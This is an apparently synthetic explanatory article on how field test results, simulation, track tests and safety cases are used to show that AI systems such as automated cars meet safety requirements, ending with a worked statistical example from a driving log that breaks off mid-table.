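# Real-world test results as the main evidence that an AI system meets its requirements

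## Requirements, field tests and safety cases

An AI system that drives a car or reads a medical scan has to meet requirements, which are checkable statements of what it must do, under which conditions, and how often it may fail. Evidence that it meets them can come from its design, from simulation, or from field results (records of how the system performed in its real environment, in trials or in service). Developers and the assessors who check their work often give field results the most weight, chiefly because the real world contains situations that nobody thought to test. Most of the evidence on how well this works comes from driving, because operators and regulators count failures and part of the mileage is public.

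### What a requirement contains

A requirement has three parts: a function, the conditions in which the system must perform it, and a permitted failure rate. Here are three for an automated car, invented for illustration:

- A component requirement: by day, the pedestrian detector misses at most 1 in 10,000 pedestrians within 50 metres.
- A behavioural requirement: the car stops for a school bus with flashing lights.
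- An outcome requirement: the car has fewer fatal crashes per mile than human drivers.

Only the pedestrian requirement states all three parts, but it counts pedestrians, while engineers usually test a detector on single camera images. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) sets requirements for SMIRK, a demonstration emergency brake that runs only in a simulator. Its detector may miss a pedestrian within 50 metres in up to 7% of images. This limit can be much looser than 1 in 10,000 because the camera delivers ten images a second and the brake does not need all of them. Misses in successive images are not independent, since a pedestrian in dark clothes against a dark hedge is hard to see in every image. Five misses in a row are therefore more likely than the 1.7 in a million that multiplication gives (0.07 to the fifth power). The per-image rate alone is not enough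 to calculate the per-pedestrian rate, so Borg and colleagues also required that, in 99% of runs of five consecutive images, the detector miss a pedestrian within 80 metres at most once.

A limit on missed pedestrians also needs a limit on false detections, because a detector that reported a pedestrian in every image would miss nobody but would keep braking needlessly. SMIRK's requirements therefore cap false detections at 0.1% per image. The team rated needless braking as the harder hazard to control because the driver has no chance to counteract it. An attentive driver can still brake for a pedestrian the system missed, though a driverless car has no such backup.

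The school-bus requirement is a traffic rule, and traffic rules don't specify a tolerable failure rate. Read literally, the rule permits no failures, and no finite run of correct stops can show that a car will never fail. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, use stop signs to show how an engineer might derive a numerical requirement from such a rule. The engineer first decides how many missed signs per 1,000 miles are tolerable, for instance by comparison with a careful and competent human driver, and then estimates how many signs a car meets in that distance. These figures give the tolerable chance of missing any one sign. The camera's frame rate and the way the car's software combines successive images determine how many images must contain a correct detection. The car's top speed and worst-case braking determine the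 distance within which detection is required. In their example, the resulting requirement is a correct detection in 95% of images in which a stop sign on the planned path is within 80 metres. They list the steps and the result but not the arithmetic in between, so the 95% is best taken as an illustration.

The fatal-crash requirement sets its rate by comparison with the crash rate of human drivers. Engineers cannot build directly to such a high-level target. For *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems*, Habibullah, Heyn and colleagues (2023) interviewed 19 practitioners at five companies about how they get from such targets to something they can build. One described starting from a goal of no more than one collision in a billion hours and dividing it among the parts of the system, then among the parts of those parts. Another thought this hopeless for an autonomous vehicle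 and said the team would begin with a rough set of requirements and "through real-world testing, discover and learn exactly how we want to behave". This approach is understandable, but driving that shaped a requirement cannot also serve as independent proof that the car meets it.

The conditions in a requirement usually refer to the operational design domain, meaning the places, speeds, weather and other conditions in which the system is meant to work. SMIRK's domain is only a rural road with a single pedestrian or object on it. The domain determines which field results count, so a million miles driven in dry suburbs are little evidence of how a system performs in snow. The system must also notice when it is leaving the domain. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a pedestrian detector meant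 only for daylight, where the car monitors the light and hands control to a human driver when it falls too low.

### Verification and validation

Verification checks whether a system meets its written requirements, and validation checks whether those requirements are the right ones, so that a system that meets them is also safe in use. The automotive standard ISO 21448 uses both to address hazards that arise even though nothing has broken, such as when a working camera system mistakes a person for a tree. As Borg and colleagues summarise it, the developer verifies the car against known hazardous scenarios, and validates it by searching for unknown ones and estimating how likely the car is to encounter those that remain. The developer adds any new hazard to the known list and, if the risk is too high, changes the system and its requirements.

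A team can verify the requirement that a self-driving car stop for school buses with flashing lights by presenting the car with such buses and counting how often it stops. Validation might turn up a bus on the far side of a divided road, which the requirement doesn't cover, or a bus with one broken lamp. Field testing serves both purposes, but validation depends on it more because a team can't script a scenario that nobody has thought of.

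### Kinds of test

Tests differ in how much of the real world they include, and the table lists them from least to most. Ground truth, in the second row, is the correct answer a tester uses to judge one output of the system.

| Kind of test | What the tester controls | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Road, weather, traffic and timing, with exact repetition | Whatever the simulator models badly or not at all |
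| Recorded real data | The choice of recordings and their ground truth | Any effect of the system's own actions on what happens next |
| Test track | The scenario, with a real car and real sensors | The variety of ordinary traffic |
| Silent running beside a human driver | Route and hours; the human does the driving | What would have followed from the system's own decisions |
| Supervised public trial | Route and hours, with a person ready to take over | What would have happened without the takeover |
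| Unsupervised service | Where and when the system operates | Events too rare to have happened yet |

Simulation makes systematic testing practical. For SMIRK, Borg and colleagues varied six factors, including the pedestrian's appearance, speed and crossing angle, which gave 2,430 combinations. They ran 25 of these, about 1%, chosen so that every pair of values occurs together at least once, and then repeated them with random changes of up to 10% in the numerical values. This method can miss failures that occur only when three factors coincide. Simulators can also mislead in ways that running more scenarios won't fix. Hawkins and colleagues point out that simulators often neglect sensor noise, such as reflections in lidar (ranging by laser), and that friction in worn parts is hard to model. Engineers call the resulting difference between simulated and real behaviour the reality gap. Connecting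 real hardware to the simulation is a partial remedy.

Track tests use a real car with real sensors and brakes, and stage the danger with driving robots and soft dummies for pedestrians. *Paving the Roadway for Safety of Automated Vehicles* (2017), an interview study of vehicle testing, found that manufacturers used tracks for release tests but ran simulations first and kept track time to a minimum because of its cost. A track suits the school-bus requirement well, since a team can park a bus, switch on the lights and repeat the approach at different speeds. It is close to useless for the fatal-crash requirement, because whether a car meets that requirement depends on how often each kind of danger comes up on public roads.

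In silent running, which Hawkins and colleagues call shadow deployment, the system runs in its real environment while something already trusted, such as the human driver of a car, does the actual work. The log can show whether the system detected each pedestrian, provided someone supplies the ground truth. It can also show that the software would have braked for a bus, but not how that stop would have gone, because the software wasn't controlling the car.

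In a supervised trial, the system influences real decisions, but people can override it. In a medical example from Hawkins and colleagues, a system for diagnosing retinal disease advises a hospital's clinicians for six months, and they make every decision themselves. Human overrides keep patients or passengers safe, but they also hide some of the failures an assessor would like to count. Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, uses what it calls counterfactual simulation to estimate what would have happened without the override, for instance whether a collision could have followed. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) rejects judging readiness by simulation alone or driving alone. Simulation adds scale, driving adds credibility, and tests on a closed course check the simulator's assumptions. Waymo is describing its own practice, but regulators have arrived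 at a similar mixture. DGITM's *Use of scenarios for safety demonstration* (2023), from the French transport ministry, describes a United Nations approach that combines audit, simulation, track tests and tests in real conditions. In November 2024 the UN forum for vehicle regulation endorsed guidelines on safety requirements and test methods for automated driving, according to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS*.

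### How test results enter a safety case

Results from several kinds of test support a verdict on a system only when an argument connects them. That argument is usually a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote templates for safety cases for the British defence laboratory Dstl, note that a claim like "the system is adequately safe" is too vague for any test to support or refute. The writer of the case therefore breaks it down into claims that can be checked directly against evidence. Writers often replace a claim about a property, such as a sensor's reliability, with the claim that the sensor meets a set of requirements. This is sound only if the requirements are well defined, complete and valid, which needs a separate argument because passing every test doesn't show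 it. Bloomfield and colleagues also have the writer record reasons for doubt, which they call defeaters, such as insufficient test coverage, and answer them in the case.

The University of York developed AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method for components that learn from data, which Hawkins and colleagues published as guidance in 2021. Its six stages are defining the scope, writing the requirements, managing the data, training the model, verifying it and deploying it. Each stage produces part of the safety argument. Test results are used mainly in the verification stage, which the pedestrian requirement can illustrate.

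The team first claims that the detector misses at most 1 in 10,000 pedestrians within 50 metres by day. Every safety requirement has such a claim and at least one verification activity. The team must then show that verification was independent of development. The developers may train and tune the detector on two sets of data, but they may not see a third. Hawkins and colleagues explain that developers who knew which images failed would find a model that handles those images, and the wider class of failure would remain. For SMIRK, one company led the training, and engineers from another company who had no part in the training led the verification.

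The team then chooses between testing, mathematical proof and a combination of the two. Proof sounds like the stronger option, but Paterson and colleagues report that current techniques do not scale to many of the neural networks that industry uses. They are also easy to misread. A guarantee that the output stays the same when each pixel changes by less than some small amount tells an assessor little about rain. So in practice testing usually carries the claim, and in AMLAS it needs support from three further claims:

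- the test results show that the detector meets the requirement;
- the test data are sufficient to verify the intent of the requirement in the operating context;
- the test platform sufficiently represents the platform on which the detector will run.

The results support only the claim at the top of that list. The claim about data is harder to support than it looks. Under AMLAS, the verification team deliberately collects difficult cases, such as a half-hidden sign in fog and low light. This is a good way to find failures, but it means the miss rate on the verification data is not the miss rate on the road, which is what the pedestrian requirement concerns. To estimate the rate on the road, the team must know how common each difficulty is in operation, and it can learn that only from records of the real environment. The University of York's *Verification of the learned model*, a short page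 of practical guidance, goes further and calls for evidence on all defined operating scenarios.

A worked example from Paterson and colleagues has the same dependence. They add increasing amounts of artificial fog to images until the detector's combined score for finding and locating stop signs drops below the required 0.90. In their invented plot this happens at a fog level of 0.5, and they argue that the detector is robust enough if normal operation brings less fog than that. Somebody still has to work out what visibility in metres corresponds to 0.5, and how often visibility on the road is worse. The argument in the 2021 guidance includes the claim that the test platform is representative but leaves it undeveloped. This is an awkward gap because much of the inference from test results to performance on the road depends on that claim.

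Even a sound test of a component doesn't show whether the whole car meets its requirements. Borg and colleagues scored a detection as correct when the area shared by the predicted box and the true box around a pedestrian was at least half the total area the two boxes covered. Some detections failed that test although the box was plainly on a pedestrian and braking would have been right. The deployment stage of AMLAS therefore includes testing the whole system in operating scenarios. Silent running, track tests and supervised trials belong in this stage, followed by monitoring for as long as the system is in use.

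Monitoring a deployed system can lead its developers to change the requirements. Paterson and colleagues mention a decision-support system for diagnosing prostate cancer, now in clinical trials and clinical use, whose developers applied AMLAS. Deployment exposed a hazard that the design-stage analysis had missed: the system could classify a sample correctly but mark too little of the tissue on the map it displayed. The developers had to reopen the hazard analysis from which they had derived the safety requirements.

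## Why field results are treated as the main evidence

People who put field results first expect any system that learns from data to produce surprises like the one with the prostate-cancer system, because nobody can fully write down what such a system should do.

### The argument

An assessor of conventional software can check that each part of the code traces back to a requirement and that each requirement has tests, and can use a coverage tool to find lines the tests never reached. Thomas and Conrad (2025), in *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains*, explain why these checks fail for a neural network that watches the track for obstacles. Training sets the network's parameters, and tracing any one of them to a requirement is practically impossible. Coverage is of little use, because the program that runs the network has so few branches that one arbitrary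 image can exercise most of it. Reviewers can't read the network as they would read code. The task also lacks a complete definition. Engineers can write "recognise persons on the track", but they rely mostly on labelled examples to convey what counts as a person, at what distance and how far hidden. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) therefore recommended that the main automotive safety standard set different requirements for functions that nobody can specify.

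Thomas and Conrad see a partial remedy in dividing the operational design domain into many small domains, each with its own required behaviour and tests. But someone has to list these domains, and a learned system can fail on features that its makers would not think to include. Wild, Becker and colleagues, in *Towards Virtual Testing of Perception in the Railway Domain*, cite experiments by Talwar and colleagues with real and synthetic data from Germany and the United States. Object detection got much worse when the training and test data differed in local features such as lane width, and these differences mattered more than how realistic the images looked.

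A real road contains such features whether or not anyone has listed them, and the system meets them there as often as it will in service. Their frequency matters because a failure rate depends on the environment as well as the system. *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments* (Schäbe and Braband, 2015) shows this with a simple model of a deterministic program, in which the full history of inputs determines each output. Most input histories lead to correct outputs, and a small set lead to wrong ones. The environment produces input histories at random, and the failure rate is the rate at which it produces histories from the small set. The same program can therefore have a low failure rate in one city and a high one in another.

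The real environment also includes the people who use the system. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in at least six incidents between 1985 and 1987. Schäbe and Braband write that one of its software faults appeared only when someone entered an unusual sequence of keystrokes within eight seconds. Operators needed practice before they could type fast enough to trigger the fault, so a test with newly trained staff would probably have missed it.

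These points make a strong case that some field evidence is necessary, but they don't show that any particular test was long or varied enough. A system encounters inputs that nobody listed only if it runs in the real environment for long enough.

### Proven in use

Engineers relied on operating history long before they used machine learning. Safety standards call a component "proven in use" when its record supports using it again, for example as an off-the-shelf part in a safety-relevant product. IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronics and software, grades safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4 (the strictest). It has an annex on judging existing software by its record. According to *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning* (2020), a developer might use the annex to show, after enough successful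 operation, that software built to SIL 1 also meets SIL 2. The annex is guidance, and Schäbe and Braband described it in 2015 as controversial and under revision.

For SIL 1, IEC 61508 calls for 300,000 hours of operation without a dangerous failure. For SIL 3 and 4, the 2003 edition of EN 50129, the standard for railway signalling, recommended a million hours of operation and at least two years' experience with different equipment. These figures are hard to reconcile, because SIL 4 permits about a thousandth of the failure rate of SIL 1, but a million hours is only about three times as much operation. The railway figure makes sense only as support for other evidence, and EN 50129 also calls for a safety analysis alongside it.

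Schäbe and Braband set out what a valid proven-in-use argument needs. The environment must be typical of the intended use, and its effects on the component must be effectively random and not change over time. The developer must add together hours only from units that are alike. Users must be able to observe every failure, and someone must record each one and all the time in use, including when a unit goes out of service. If each fault is also rare and independent of the others, failures occur like random events at a constant average rate, as the standard statistical methods assume.

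They then apply the argument to the Therac-25 on the day before its first accident. On their rough assumptions, counting each treatment as an hour, it had run for about 50,000 hours without a failure. That is a sixth of what SIL 1 requires, so an assessor who followed the rule would have rejected the claim.

Ariane 5's developers reused a guidance subsystem from Ariane 4 and cut back testing because of its record. The new rocket had greater horizontal acceleration, which produced a number too large for the software to convert. The main and back-up computers both crashed, and the first flight, in June 1996, failed. Even a perfect record on Ariane 4 would not have shown that the subsystem would work on Ariane 5's trajectory, which Ariane 4 never flew.

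The rule that the component must stay the same is particularly hard for AI systems to meet. Schäbe and Braband conclude that a bug fix usually makes a new component. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) describes the condition as strict: the compiled program and the processor should be completely identical to those with the operating record, and IEC 61508 calls for a long history, for example a year or more. A developer who retrains a model every few months never builds up that history unless a further argument connects the versions. Comparing railway systems raises a similar problem. Driverless metros have a long record, but Thomas and Conrad point out that they run in a protected environment, so a developer can transfer only some of their safety objectives to a train on an open line.

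### What standards and laws require

Proven-in-use clauses come closest to making an operating record the main evidence. Nearly all the newer texts on automated driving and AI treat field results as one form of evidence among others.

| Text | Status in October 2026 | Role of field results |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262, proven-in-use clause | Standard, 2018 edition | Can replace some development evidence for an unchanged item |
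| ISO 21448 | Standard, 2022 | Help to find unknown hazards, after analysis and tests of known ones |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Specification, 2024; extends the two standards above to errors of AI components | One kind of evidence in a safety argument |
| UL 4600 | US standard for safety cases of autonomous products | Evidence in the safety case, which the developer updates from experience in service |
| Fraunhofer AI Assessment Catalog | Voluntary guide, English edition 2023 | Compulsory within the guide, beside tests of the component |
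| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | EU law on approval of fully automated vehicles | Part of the approval tests, then a yearly check |
| UN rules on automated driving | Adopted June 2026 | One of several kinds of validation, then monitoring |
| EU AI Act, Article 60 | Part of the Act adopted in 2024 | Permits tests in real-world conditions without requiring them |

*Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023), from the German research organisation Fraunhofer, makes the most explicit demand for field tests. It calls for "extensive real-world tests" of the AI component once it is part of the finished application. Developers must then measure performance again, check running time, and check whether the rest of the application has changed the component's inputs. The tests should cover every regular situation, which for a machine that sorts apples means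 every combination of colour, variety and size. Where complete coverage is impossible, as it is for a car in traffic, developers must choose the most important cases and justify the choice. The catalogue also requires tests on unseen data, a systematic search for weaknesses and, where coverage is incomplete, quality control of new inputs during operation. *From Skill Extraction to Multistakeholder Recommendation* (2026) notes that such catalogues don't by themselves establish conformity with the EU AI Act, and that the official standards meant to support the Act are still incomplete.

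For fully automated vehicles, EU Regulation 2022/1426 combines tests with an audit of the design and of the manufacturer's safety management. *Tests and Audit Requirements*, a report by Régnier, Girard-Satabin and colleagues for the French research project PRISSMA, summarises the rules. Approval tests may use simulation, a track or real traffic, but not simulation alone, and the approval authority must conduct or witness a minimum set. Lane keeping and collision avoidance are to be tested on a track, and responses to national traffic rules and different road layouts on the road. After approval, the manufacturer must report safety-critical occurrences immediately. It must also check the earlier evidence against field results by showing every year that performance in the field is consistent with what the authority assessed before release.

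The five pillars of the UN method are an audit, simulation, track tests, real-world tests and monitoring in service. Régnier and colleagues report that the UN documents describe real-world tests as valuable because they put the vehicle in its intended conditions, including bridges and tunnels that a track may lack. However, these tests are difficult to control or repeat and can endanger the public. The documents describe an audit as a more robust demonstration of safety than a few test runs, and data from vehicles in service as the most realistic evidence. The manufacturer decides how many tests to run under each pillar. Skoglund, Thorsén and colleagues (2025), in *Demonstrating a Scenario-Based Safety Assurance Framework in Practice*, add that the method gives little practical guidance on acceptance criteria or on which tests belong in which environment. Manufacturers therefore have considerable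 freedom over how much they rely on real-world tests to show that a vehicle is safe.

In June 2026 the UN forum for vehicle regulation adopted this approach as binding rules, in identical versions under two international agreements, one of which is UN Regulation 185. Press accounts differ on when the rules take effect. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* quotes a UN official who expects January 2027, while WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) gives a date roughly a month after adoption. January is more plausible for Regulation 185, since rules under its agreement normally take at least six months to enter into force.

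The UN rules require an automated car to drive at least as well as a competent human driver, according to WAM. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's commentary on the draft, notes that the draft sets no single performance figure and relies on a safety case. The Japanese co-chair of the drafting group similarly said that the drafts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests, according to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS IWG* shows that the group has already listed the provisions on safety cases and monitoring for amendment or improvement.

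### The case for design and process evidence

A good field record may be luck, which is one reason to give field results less weight. A rather dangerous fleet may go a year without a serious crash, and when such events are rare, a practicable test may be too short to distinguish it from a safe fleet. Tests also find only the faults they trigger. Skoglund and colleagues consider conventional real-world testing impractical as the main method for highly automated vehicles, because there are too many scenarios to evaluate.

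Evidence from inside a system can reveal a fault that doesn't show in its results. Poretschkin and colleagues describe an image classifier that separated ships from other objects. Using a heat map, which shows the parts of an image that most influenced a decision, the developers found that the classifier was relying on the pattern of waves rather than the ship. A classifier like this could do well in a long trial at sea and then fail in a calm harbour. The developers retrained their classifier on images with more varied waves.

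Aviation and carmaking have traditionally relied much on how a system is developed to show that it is safe. DO-178, the aviation software standard, requires rigorous methods meant to prevent errors from the start, and *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* (2021) credits such methods with a good safety record. ISO 26262 applies the same principle to cars. In *Toward a Harmonized Approach*, Loba, Salem and colleagues (2025) want the safety argument for automated vehicles to cover the development process and its compliance with standards and laws, as well as the finished product. Evidence about the development process is available before the vehicle is driven on a public road, when developers most need it.

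But most of that good record comes from software whose engineers could state what the code should do and check that it did. There is much less experience to show that a given set of development practices will keep a neural network's failure rate below a given level. Even for established design patterns, the evidence may be weaker than their reputation suggests. *Assurance of System Safety* (2019) surveyed patterns that engineers call best practice or proven in use, and concluded that nobody knows whether they deserve those labels.

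So process evidence affects how much weight a good field record deserves, but it can't simply replace field results. Field results are the strongest evidence when they are bad. If a car keeps failing to detect pedestrians in daylight, no evidence about its development can show that it meets the pedestrian requirement. A clean record is weaker evidence, and an assessor has more reason to trust it if the design was sound and testers had already searched hard for faults. The assessor also needs to know which system produced the record. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) treats field data as one type of evidence among several and says the data should be recent, authentic and traceable to system versions.

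### The danger of testing in public

Road tests impose risk on people who have not agreed to take part. On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept changing its classification of her and never correctly predicted her path. The software was not designed to account for pedestrians crossing outside a marked crossing. When it finally recognised the danger, it waited one second before responding, a delay Uber had added to prevent needless braking. Uber had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own system was driving.

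The Tempe crash happened in a supervised test, although supervision and staged expansion are the safeguards developers usually cite. The investigators found that the operator behind the wheel had been looking at her phone. They named her inattention as the probable cause and Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of its operators as contributing factors. Uber had earlier reduced the crew from two people to one. People find it hard to stay alert while watching a system that rarely needs help, so a human supervisor is a safeguard only if whoever runs the trial plans for that difficulty. When Uber returned to public roads in December 2018, it put two employees in each car and limited the speed.

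The Tempe crash is also a poor example of the unknown hazards that justify road testing, because people crossing away from marked crossings are a known hazard. Uber could have staged the situation repeatedly on a track at night, with a dummy and a bicycle. Teams should test for known hazards before they look for unknown ones in traffic.

Field results may be the most persuasive evidence at the end, but other evidence has to justify the field test first. French law builds this order into its approval process for automated transport services, which Régnier and colleagues describe in four stages. The vehicle first needs type approval. The designer then makes a safety case for the technical system on a general type of route, and the organiser of the service writes a preliminary case for the actual route, with a programme of tests. Only the final safety case contains all the test results. Independent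 bodies review the three cases and attend the tests before the service opens.

Article 60 of the EU AI Act puts different limits on tests of high-risk AI in areas such as hiring and credit. As adopted in 2024, it requires a test plan approved by the authorities, oversight by qualified people and, in most cases, informed consent from the people affected. A test may last six months, with one extension of up to six more. The tester must also be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. These conditions suit a hiring tool, because an employer can reconsider a rejected applicant. They would not have protected Elaine Herzberg, because testers don't ask pedestrians for consent and can't reverse a fatal collision.

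Road tests have to rely on attentive supervisors, low speeds and easy routes for safety, all of which make the results less informative about driverless service at normal speed. A developer can relax these limits gradually, using the results of each step to justify the next, but each step still exposes the public to conditions the earlier results did not cover.

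## From a driving log to a verdict on one requirement

A developer who uses one stage of road testing to justify the next has to turn a driving log into a verdict. Salako and Muhammad (2026) work through a complete example in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*. The example concerns a safety monitor, a separate program in an automated car that checks each manoeuvre the driving software proposes and either allows it or intervenes, for instance by braking. Their log is synthetic, but a real assessment would follow the same steps.

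### Decisions to make before the test

Suppose the requirement is that the monitor fail at most 2 times in 10,000 (an invented pass mark). Before seeing any results, the assessor has to decide what counts as a failure, what unit the 10,000 refers to, where the requirement applies, what confidence level to use, how long the test will be, and what reasons justify discarding data.

The monitor can fail by allowing a dangerous manoeuvre (a missed intervention) or by stopping a safe one (a needless intervention). Salako and Muhammad judge its decisions by a rule written in advance, under which an intervention is correct only if continuing would have broken a stated safety condition, such as a minimum distance to other road users. The rule must not use the monitor's own danger score, since the monitor would then be judged by its own output. Some outputs have no natural line between success and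 failure. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) points out that a network that predicts a steering angle is always off by some amount, so someone has to choose how large an error counts as a failure.

The requirement applies to a slice of operation, a part of the operational design domain narrow enough for a single failure rate to make sense. The slice in the example is city driving by day on dry roads, at junctions with traffic lights, at 10 to 15 metres per second (36 to 54 km/h), with version 5.2 of the software. The boundaries are strict. At one point in the sample log the car reaches 15.1 metres per second, so that decision does not count, although the decisions just before and after it do.

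### What counts as one trial

Camera frames give the most trials, but neighbouring frames are nearly identical. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, assume that frames less than a metre apart are strongly correlated and that little correlation remains after 10 metres. They call this assumption ad hoc. At 50 km/h and 30 frames a second, it would mean that roughly one frame in 2 to one frame in 20 counts as a separate trial.

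Salako and Muhammad count each decision by the monitor as a trial, but these decisions aren't independent. In their sample log, the distance to an object ahead falls from 24.6 to 20.9 metres over six decisions, which takes half a second at the stated closing speed. At that rate the car would make 50,000 decisions in under an hour and a half, and a monitor that misjudged one parked lorry could be wrong ten times in a second. They accept that independence is only approximate. When they allowed for doubt about independence, the confidence an assessor could safely draw from a failure-free record first rose with more decisions and then fell, because a long easy stretch of driving can also produce a long run of successes.

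An encounter, the whole approach to one object or hazard, is closer to a separate trial, but counting encounters leaves out how long each failure lasts. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Silence Is Not Assurance*, studied the dashboard status that shows drivers whether their lane-keeping system detects the lane markings. In Toyota and Lexus cars, the status switched to "not detected" about eight times as often when something covered the markings as when they were clear. Outages with covered markings were only half as long, about 12 seconds on average, so the share of time in that state rose much less, from 31% to 55%. A requirement therefore has to specify whether it limits how often outages start or the share of time they take up.

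Counting miles works well for an outcome requirement such as a limit on fatal crashes, because the car is exposed to that risk all the time, but it works badly for the monitor, because a mile of empty road hardly tests it.

The trial should also resemble the event the requirement is about. In a count of wrong frames, mistaking a tree for a street lamp, which may change nothing, counts the same as missing a pedestrian, which can be fatal. *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar, 2025) compared prediction errors on recorded data with failures when the same software drove in simulation. The two correlated poorly, even worse than earlier studies had reported, because small errors can compound once the software controls the car.

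### Logging and ground truth

For every decision, the log needs the monitor's inputs and output, the software version, and enough about the conditions to place the decision in a slice. Salako and Muhammad cite a precedent for logging on this scale, a large American trial of connected-vehicle warnings that recorded vehicle signals ten times a second with synchronised video. Analysts later reviewed the recordings and sorted the warnings into valid, false and missed.

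Much of a log may turn out to be unusable. Yang and colleagues began with about 82 hours of driving and kept 11. Most of the 41 car models in the data did not broadcast the lane status in a form the team could decode, and the team also removed duplicate clips and clips whose signals were not synchronized. These are good reasons to exclude data, but an assessor who thought of them only after seeing the failures could use them to discard those failures.

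The assessor then needs the ground truth for each decision. If the monitor allows a manoeuvre and nobody else steps in, the rest of the drive shows whether the car broke the safety condition. If it did, the monitor missed an intervention. An intervention changes what happens next, so the drive no longer shows whether it was needed. If the car brakes and nothing hits it, the braking may have prevented a collision, or there may never have been any danger. The assessor can call the intervention needless only after reconstructing what would have happened without it. If a supervising driver took over before any harm was done, the assessor needs the same reconstruction to decide whether the monitor missed an intervention.

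Waymo's counterfactual simulations show how such a reconstruction works. Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020), in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, describe the steps for a case in which the operator switched off automated driving:

1. Waymo gives the car's recorded position, speed and sensor data to the same software version that was driving, and simulates how the car would have continued.
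2. It checks whether the simulated car ever overlaps the recorded position of another road user.
3. If it does, Waymo replaces the other road user's recorded movement with a model of how a person would have reacted.
4. If the two still touch, Waymo estimates the severity of the collision.

The third step is necessary because other people would have responded if the car had manoeuvred differently. In an example from Schwall and colleagues, the automated car slows for a pedestrian who isn't going to cross, and the operator takes over and speeds up again, so the driver behind never has to brake. A simulation that removed the takeover but replayed that driver's recorded movement would show a rear-end collision that an attentive person would probably have avoided.

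Waymo applied the method to 6.1 million miles driven with operators in 2019. More than 99.9% of the takeovers led to no simulated contact. Those miles and another 65,000 driverless miles included 47 contacts, 18 actual and 29 simulated. Most of the count therefore depends on Waymo's unpublished model of human reactions. The model gives a single response to each situation, whereas real drivers vary and a distracted one might have crashed. Schwall and colleagues call the simulations "informative, but not definitive".

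In the sample log from Salako and Muhammad, the correct answer changes from "intervene" to "allow" and back within about a third of a second. In a real log, such a change would more likely come from an error in the reconstruction than from a danger that vanished and returned, which is a further reason for care.

### From counts to a verdict

Salako and Muhammad suppose that the slice contains 50,000 decisions, with 2 needless interventions, 2 missed ones and 49,996 correct decisions. The observed failure rate is 0.8 in 10,000, well below the pass mark of 2 in 10,000. But a somewhat worse monitor could have had a lucky run, so the assessor compares the pass mark with a confidence bound, the highest failure rate still compatible with the results. For 95% confidence this is the rate $p$ at which a test of this size would produce four failures or fewer only 5% of the time:

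$$\sum_{j=0}^{4}\binom{50000}{j}\,p^{j}(1-p)^{50000-j}=0.05$$

The solution is a bound of about 1.8 in 10,000, a rate at which we would expect nine failures. This is below 2 in 10,000, so the monitor passes on this count. Gottschalk and colleagues use the same exact test for accident rates.

But most of those 50,000 decisions were easy. Suppose only 1,000 of them called for an intervention. A monitor that never intervened would be right 98% of the time but useless. Ferreira and colleagues warn that overall accuracy misleads when one kind of case dominates. They list two rates: the share of dangerous cases that the monitor let through and the share of safe cases that it stopped.

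| Failures counted | Trials counted | Observed, per 10,000 | 95% upper bound, per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of either type | 50,000 decisions | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| 2 missed | 50,000 decisions | 0.4 | 1.3 |
| 2 missed | 1,000 that called for intervention | 20 | 63 |
| 2 needless | 49,000 that did not | 0.4 | 1.3 |

The same two misses give a miss rate that meets the pass mark if the assessor divides them by all decisions, but one about thirty times too high if the assessor divides by only the decisions that called for intervention. The second denominator is better for a safety requirement because the monitor is there to handle dangerous cases. The rate per decision helps estimate how many misses to expect in an hour of driving, but it can also improve just because the car drives somewhere quieter.

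A bound above the pass mark doesn't always show that a system fails the requirement. Here the result does show failure, or very nearly, because a monitor that only just met a limit of 2 in 10,000 would miss two or more of 1,000 dangerous cases less than 2% of the time. If the pass mark had been 50 in 10,000, the verdict would have been "not shown", because the observed rate is below that figure but the bound is above it. An assessor can work out before anyone drives that 1,000 dangerous cases are too few to show that the monitor meets a limit of 2 in 10,000, since even with no misses the bound would be about 30 in 10,000.

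The last three rows cannot be filled in if the log records only that four failures occurred. Salako and Muhammad show that leaving out the failure type can also make an assessor overconfident.

### Wrong labels

These calculations assume that the ground-truth labels are correct, and Salako and Muhammad's model does not cover uncertain labels. If 1 label in 1,000 were wrong at random, the 50,000 decisions would produce about 50 false failures alongside the 4 real ones. A team would probably notice and recheck every case in which the monitor and the label disagree. But if both are wrong in the same way, they agree, and the team doesn't recheck the case. Rechecking only the disagreements can therefore remove failures from the count but never add any. The team should also recheck a random sample of the agreements, although finding no errors in 1,000 of them could still leave about 150 hidden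 failures in the whole log.

Measured error rates in driving data are much higher than 1 in 1,000. In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) had people relabel KITTI and Cityscapes, two widely used collections of street scenes. At least 11 people judged each object.

| | KITTI | Cityscapes |
|---|---|---|
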